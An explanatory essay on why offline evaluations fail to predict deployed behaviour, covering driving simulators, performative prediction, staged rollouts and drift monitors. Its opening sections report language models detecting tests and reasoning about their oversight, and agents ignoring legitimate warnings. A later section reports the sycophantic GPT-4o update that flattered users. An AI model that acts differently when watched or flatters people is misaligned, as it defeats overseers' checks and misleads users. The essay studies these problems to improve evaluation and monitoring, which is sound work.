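Another reason to use real conversations is that models can often detect artificial tests. A model may behave differently when it detects one, and its results then don't apply to real use. Here the policy is the same in testing and in real use, and the shift comes from the situations the testers chose.

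Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from real use or a test, and used two other monitors to read the model's reasoning. The table compares real and replayed conversations with two groups of alignment tests, one for scheming and one for gaming the reward.

| Share of records | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests |
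|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning considers how it is overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

The replay was much closer to real use than the tests were. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a candidate would detect that another model had written the earlier replies.

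*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents using six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable real situations. All six models succeeded less often in the test, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models will behave better when they detect a test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the real situations came from Codex. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

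This is probably because the models often misunderstood what was being tested. The right response was to obey a warning, but some models thought the test was about prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. An agent that suspects such an attack has a reason to ignore the warning. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when the model guessed the test's purpose correctly and 22.8% when it thought the test was about prompt injection.

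That difference alone wouldn't prove that the guess caused the failure, because harder cases might also be more confusing. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose affect the results. It is less clear how much of the original gap they explain, because the test cases only approximately matched the real situations, which may have been easier.

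A developer can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed amount to every score, because the gap was more than three times as large for some models as for others. The scores may still help to rank models, since OpenAI reports that those with better test results also tended to do better in real use. This evidence is weak because it comes from only six models.

More capable models are better at noticing small inconsistencies, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to its successor. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic now bases some of its test scenarios on real internal records, but says its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models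 grow more capable*. Developers therefore can't assume that the close match between real and replayed conversations for GPT-5.2 will hold for later models, and have to measure it again for each one.

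## What changes once the new policy is in use?

A log contains people's reactions to the old policy but not to the new one. A replayed conversation, for example, stops at the new model's reply, so no user answers it. Researchers have measured this gap most thoroughly in driving, where they can test the same policy on recordings and in an interactive simulator.

### Other drivers in a replay

When a driving policy changes lanes in front of a recorded car, the replay keeps that car on its recorded path, though a real driver might brake or swerve. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a widely used driving benchmark, gives the example of overtaking. Whether to continue or pull back in depends on what the other cars do next, and a recording doesn't include how they would respond to the new policy.

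An open-loop test compares a policy's choices with a recording. A closed-loop test carries out those choices in a simulator, so they affect the situations the policy faces next. Its errors can then build up, as they did for copied policies, and other road users may react to it. Many closed-loop tests let errors build up but don't simulate other road users' reactions.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 driving models and tested them in CARLA, a simulated town with traffic and pedestrians. They compared each model's steering error on recorded expert driving with the share of trips it completed. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared error and success was only 0.39, ignoring the sign. Two models had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them.

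The correlation depended heavily on the choice of recordings. It rose to 0.54 when the recorded driver's steering included random disturbances, and to 0.77 when the test also used images from cameras pointing to the sides. The side-camera images resemble what a car sees after drifting off course, as do the shifted images that Pomerleau made for training.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 models on longer and harder routes. They used CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations. The two error measures that had done best in 2018 did worse here.

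| Measure on recorded driving | Correlation with trips completed (2018) | Correlation with driving score (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction (left, straight or right) | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Error large relative to the correct steering angle | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Error weighted by the model's uncertainty | not tested | 0.69 |

Aich and colleagues developed the measure in the last row. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and gives more weight to errors where the predictions vary most. The researchers also optimised how it combines several kinds of error, so it may do less well on new models. In tests with a small radio-controlled car on longer outdoor routes, a plain average of the errors agreed better with the driving score than this measure did.

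Open-loop tests can also favour the wrong kind of policy. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found that learned policies did best on nuPlan's open-loop test, while policies with hand-written rules did best in closed loop. In closed loop, a set of rules more than twenty years old beat every learned policy tested in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). But nuPlan's simulated drivers follow similar rules, which may give rule-based policies an unfair advantage.

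### Better scores from replays

*NAVSIM* (2024) still uses recordings but scores a plan by its consequences instead of its distance from what the human driver did. The policy receives real camera images once and outputs a path that is then fixed for four seconds. Software moves the car along that path while all other traffic moves as it did in the recording. A plan that causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of progress, safety margin and comfort.

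The researchers also removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. On an older benchmark, a policy that ignored the cameras had matched the best methods because most scenes involved driving straight ahead. On NAVSIM, such a policy scored 66, compared with about 84 for policies that used cameras and 95 for human drivers.

Across 151 policies, the NAVSIM score agreed better with nuPlan's closed-loop results than a score based on distance from the human's path. But in most of the closed-loop tests the other cars also followed recordings, so the comparison mainly concerns the build-up of errors. The agreement hardly changed when the other cars could react, but those cars only followed simple rules along the centre of their lanes. The researchers warn that a high NAVSIM score doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving.

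*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a second stage, in which the policy plans again from artificial images of places it might have reached. It reports that the resulting scores correlate strongly with nuPlan's closed-loop scores. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still distinguishes this method from Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that is closed-loop throughout.

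*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores for eight methods. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. With only eight methods, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.98, and the methods differed in their sensors and training data. For the older distance measure, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 across seven methods, but the correlation calculated from its published figures is about −0.14. With so few methods, neither value can be distinguished from zero.

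The largest disagreement concerned SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which NAVSIM rewards and Bench2Drive penalises as too slow. That explanation is doubtful because SafeDrive had a higher NAVSIM progress score than both methods that overtook it, and the version of the Bench2Drive score used here reports slow driving separately. Differences in how other cars reacted could also explain the result, but the published scores don't show this.

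Replays therefore seem good enough to reject poor driving policies, but not to choose between two good ones. Even the closed-loop results depend on how realistic the simulated drivers are, and most of these studies did not compare those drivers with real traffic.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem for predictions that guide decisions. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it is supposed to predict. If a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

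Suppose a bank used to charge a group of borrowers its lowest interest rate, and 6% of them defaulted. It now bases their interest rate on a predicted default rate p, and the true default rate becomes 6% + 0.4 × p. If the bank predicts 6%, 8.4% default. If it retrains on the new data and predicts 8.4%, the true default rate rises to 9.4%. The next round gives 9.7%, and with further retraining the rate settles at 10%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, because retraining there returns the same model.

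They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. For the squared error of a single prediction, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ε × β / γ. In the bank's case that factor is 0.4, so the distance shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.6 and then to 0.64.

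A stronger reaction can prevent retraining from settling. Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road if the predicted delay is long. If the true delay in minutes is 30 − 1.5 × prediction (so ε is 1.5), a prediction of 10 leads to a delay of 15. Retraining on each new delay then produces delays of 7.5, 18.75 and about 1.9. The swings grow each time, although a prediction of 12 would have been correct.

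*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges in more cases when it uses data from earlier rounds. If the app trains on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds, its predictions do settle at 12.

The convergence guarantee also requires the loss to meet a curvature condition. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its conditions fails, and deep neural networks generally don't meet this one. The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. This assumption fails when users grow tired of a message, because their reactions depend on what they received before.

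### Why a stable model may not be the best one

The bank's stable prediction of 10% is accurate, but its average squared error is 0.09. If the bank predicted zero for everyone and charged its lowest interest rate, only 6% would default and the error would be 0.06. Retraining never leads to this better solution because each round fits the prediction to the current borrowers without accounting for how the prediction affects whether they default.

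Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the best one if the reaction is weak enough. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems with a stronger reaction where retraining converges to the only stable model, which has the highest loss of any model. A company therefore can't conclude that its model is good just because retraining no longer changes it.

The model with the lowest prediction error is not always the one people want. A bank that lowers its error by making loans affordable also helps its customers. But a news site could lower its error by making its readers' tastes narrower and easier to predict, which few readers would want.

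### Learners that change their own inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a system to use such shortcuts. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour.

In one of their tests, a program chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The researchers trained the program on its immediate reward only, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which trains several copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, many programs learned to cooperate. A program that cooperated in the previous round has a higher reward in the current one,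 so the selection step tends to copy it.

Selection between copies was not the only cause of cooperation. Q-learning, set to ignore future rewards, also cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so most of its data on cooperation came from rounds that followed cooperation, where rewards were higher.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing a reader an article increased that kind of reader's interest in similar articles, and kinds of readers who disliked what they saw used the site less. The recommender learned to predict which article a reader would click. After a few hundred steps, usually only one kind of reader was left. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests change faster and further. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than about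 60% accurate.

Krueger and colleagues built these reactions into the simulation, so its results are not evidence about how real readers change, but they do show that the training method can affect the size of the shift even when the stated goal stays the same. Companies that repeatedly keep whichever version scores best in live tests also select between copies, and could unintentionally favour versions that change their users.

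One proposed remedy moves learners between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner doesn't benefit from the changes it causes. This mostly worked in simple tests, but not in a news simulation.

### Releasing a policy in stages

The most direct way to measure reactions is to give the new policy to a small random group of users and compare them with users who still have the old one. Both groups face the same competitors, seasons and news, so these can't explain a difference between them.

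Suppose the message service wants to confirm that sending B to 20% of users raises the response rate from 0.52 to 0.54. It needs about 9,800 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. If only one user in twenty gets the new policy, it needs about 5,100 users on the new policy and 97,500 on the old one. The unequal split takes longer, but it exposes fewer people to a policy that might be worse.

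A small release can still miss effects that depend on how many people use the policy. Suppose a main road takes 20 minutes and a side street takes 10, plus 0.2 minutes for every 1% of drivers sent there. An app that sends 1% of drivers down the side street saves each of them almost 10 minutes. If it sends everyone there, the journey takes 30 minutes. One solution is to randomise by city, so that everyone in a city gets the same policy. But there are far fewer cities than drivers, so the comparison is less precise.

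### Keeping some users on the old policy

After a full release, a company can keep a small random share of users on the old policy. Suppose the message service sends B to 95% of users and keeps the other 5% on the old policy, which sends A nine times out of ten. If B's response rate then falls from 0.70 to 0.60 in the main group, comparing the two groups can help to explain why.

| Situation | B, new policy | B, old policy | A, old policy |
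|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A competitor sends similar messages | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Users tire of receiving B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With 200,000 users, 10,000 stay on the old policy and about 1,000 of them get B. The standard error of the response rate for those 1,000 is about 0.014, so a fall of 0.10 would be easy to see. The service loses about 1.3% of its responses by keeping the 10,000 on the old policy, but it gets new randomised data for evaluating later policies.

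The same comparison can be made for situations. If the maintenance company splits its machines at random between the cautious crew's policy and the target policy, the difference between the two groups in how often inspections find a worn machine is policy-induced shift. If machines in the crew's group also start to wear out faster, something outside the policy has changed.

The method can fail if the new policy affects people who don't receive it. If the competitor started its messages in response to the switch to B, both groups would respond less often, and the service would wrongly conclude that the switch did not cause the drop. In medicine, doctors also can't ethically keep patients on an old treatment once they know that the new one is better.

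### Alarms for a falling reward

A company can also monitor the new policy continuously with a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses after every user, for example that B's response rate is still 0.70 and that it has fallen to 0.60. The test starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.7 after each response and by 0.4 / 0.3 after each non-response, and raises an alarm when the value reaches 20. If the rate stays at 0.70, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. If the rate is 0.60 from the start, the alarm comes after about 140 users on average.

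This version is slow to detect a fall that comes later. After 10,000 users at the normal rate, the value is so close to zero that a fall would take about 9,700 more users to detect. The CUSUM method, which Page introduced in 1954, solves this by resetting the value to 1 whenever it drops below 1. The test can then detect a fall quickly whenever it comes, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. With a threshold of 20, this happens roughly once every 1,000 users, and a real fall takes about 100 users to detect. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms come roughly once every 60,000 users, and detection takes about 270.

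These tests need rewards that arrive soon after the decision. If the reward is whether a patient is alive a year later, many more patients will have received the treatment before the first results arrive.

### Unfamiliar situations and failing robots

A detector of unfamiliar situations can work before any rewards are known. It measures how much each new situation differs from those in the log, for example by the distance between their features or by how much several trained networks disagree. The developer sets a threshold that only 1% of held-out logged situations exceed. If 10% of situations exceed it after release, the policy is reaching situations the log barely covers.

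Such an alarm doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. A good new policy is supposed to reach different situations, and a detector trained on the cautious crew's log would flag worn machines as unusual. The detector can also miss failures in familiar situations.

Failure detectors for robots combine several signs of trouble, such as an unusual camera image, contradictory action plans generated for the same moment, or a task that has stopped progressing. A detector can also be a classifier trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts.

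False alarms add up over a trajectory, as a copied policy's mistakes do, so a low rate per decision isn't enough. At 1% per step, most successful trajectories of 100 steps would contain at least one false alarm. The developer can avoid this by recording the highest warning score in each of 99 successful trajectories and using the 95th lowest of these scores as the threshold. On average, at most 5% of later successful trajectories will then exceed it, provided they come from the same conditions. If the policy or workplace changes, the developer has to set the threshold again.

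Suppose this detector also catches 90% of failures, and the robot fails in 5% of attempts. In 1,000 attempts it would catch 45 of 50 failures and interrupt about 48 successful attempts, so more than half of its alarms would be false. If the robot failed in only 1% of attempts, about 85% of its alarms would be false. A detection rate is therefore useful only together with the false-alarm rate and the failure rate. Readers also need to know how early the alarms come, because an alarm that comes too late to stop the robot dropping a glass still counts as a detection.

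### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its checks. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small randomised test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the favourable results. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The rollback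 to the previous version began on 28 April and took about 24 hours.

A larger test group would probably not have helped. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and OpenAI says such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The live test also relied on ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the product, and a flattering model can do well on all three. The test may have measured quite accurately what users liked, but it had no good measure of whether the answers were honest or good for them.

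Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Months of flattering answers could affect someone's decisions, even if a single one is harmless.

OpenAI says that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. It has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if live tests look good, and to give more weight to the judgement of expert testers.

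### Testing tasks at their real length

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) advises that evaluations should match the kind and length of the tasks a model will do in use. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a forbidden action at each step. A 20-step test would contain at least one such action 2% of the time, while a 2,000-step task would contain one 86% of the time. The difference would be greater if the agent tried forbidden actions only after many permitted ones had failed.

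OpenAI also says that test conditions will never match real use perfectly. It therefore recommends a limited release with close monitoring and the ability to pause the release or restore the old model. Its own monitor for long tasks checks the whole sequence of actions, because each action can look acceptable alone. The monitor can pause the agent until the user has reviewed what it did. A pause prevents further damage, but it can't recover a deleted file or a sent message.
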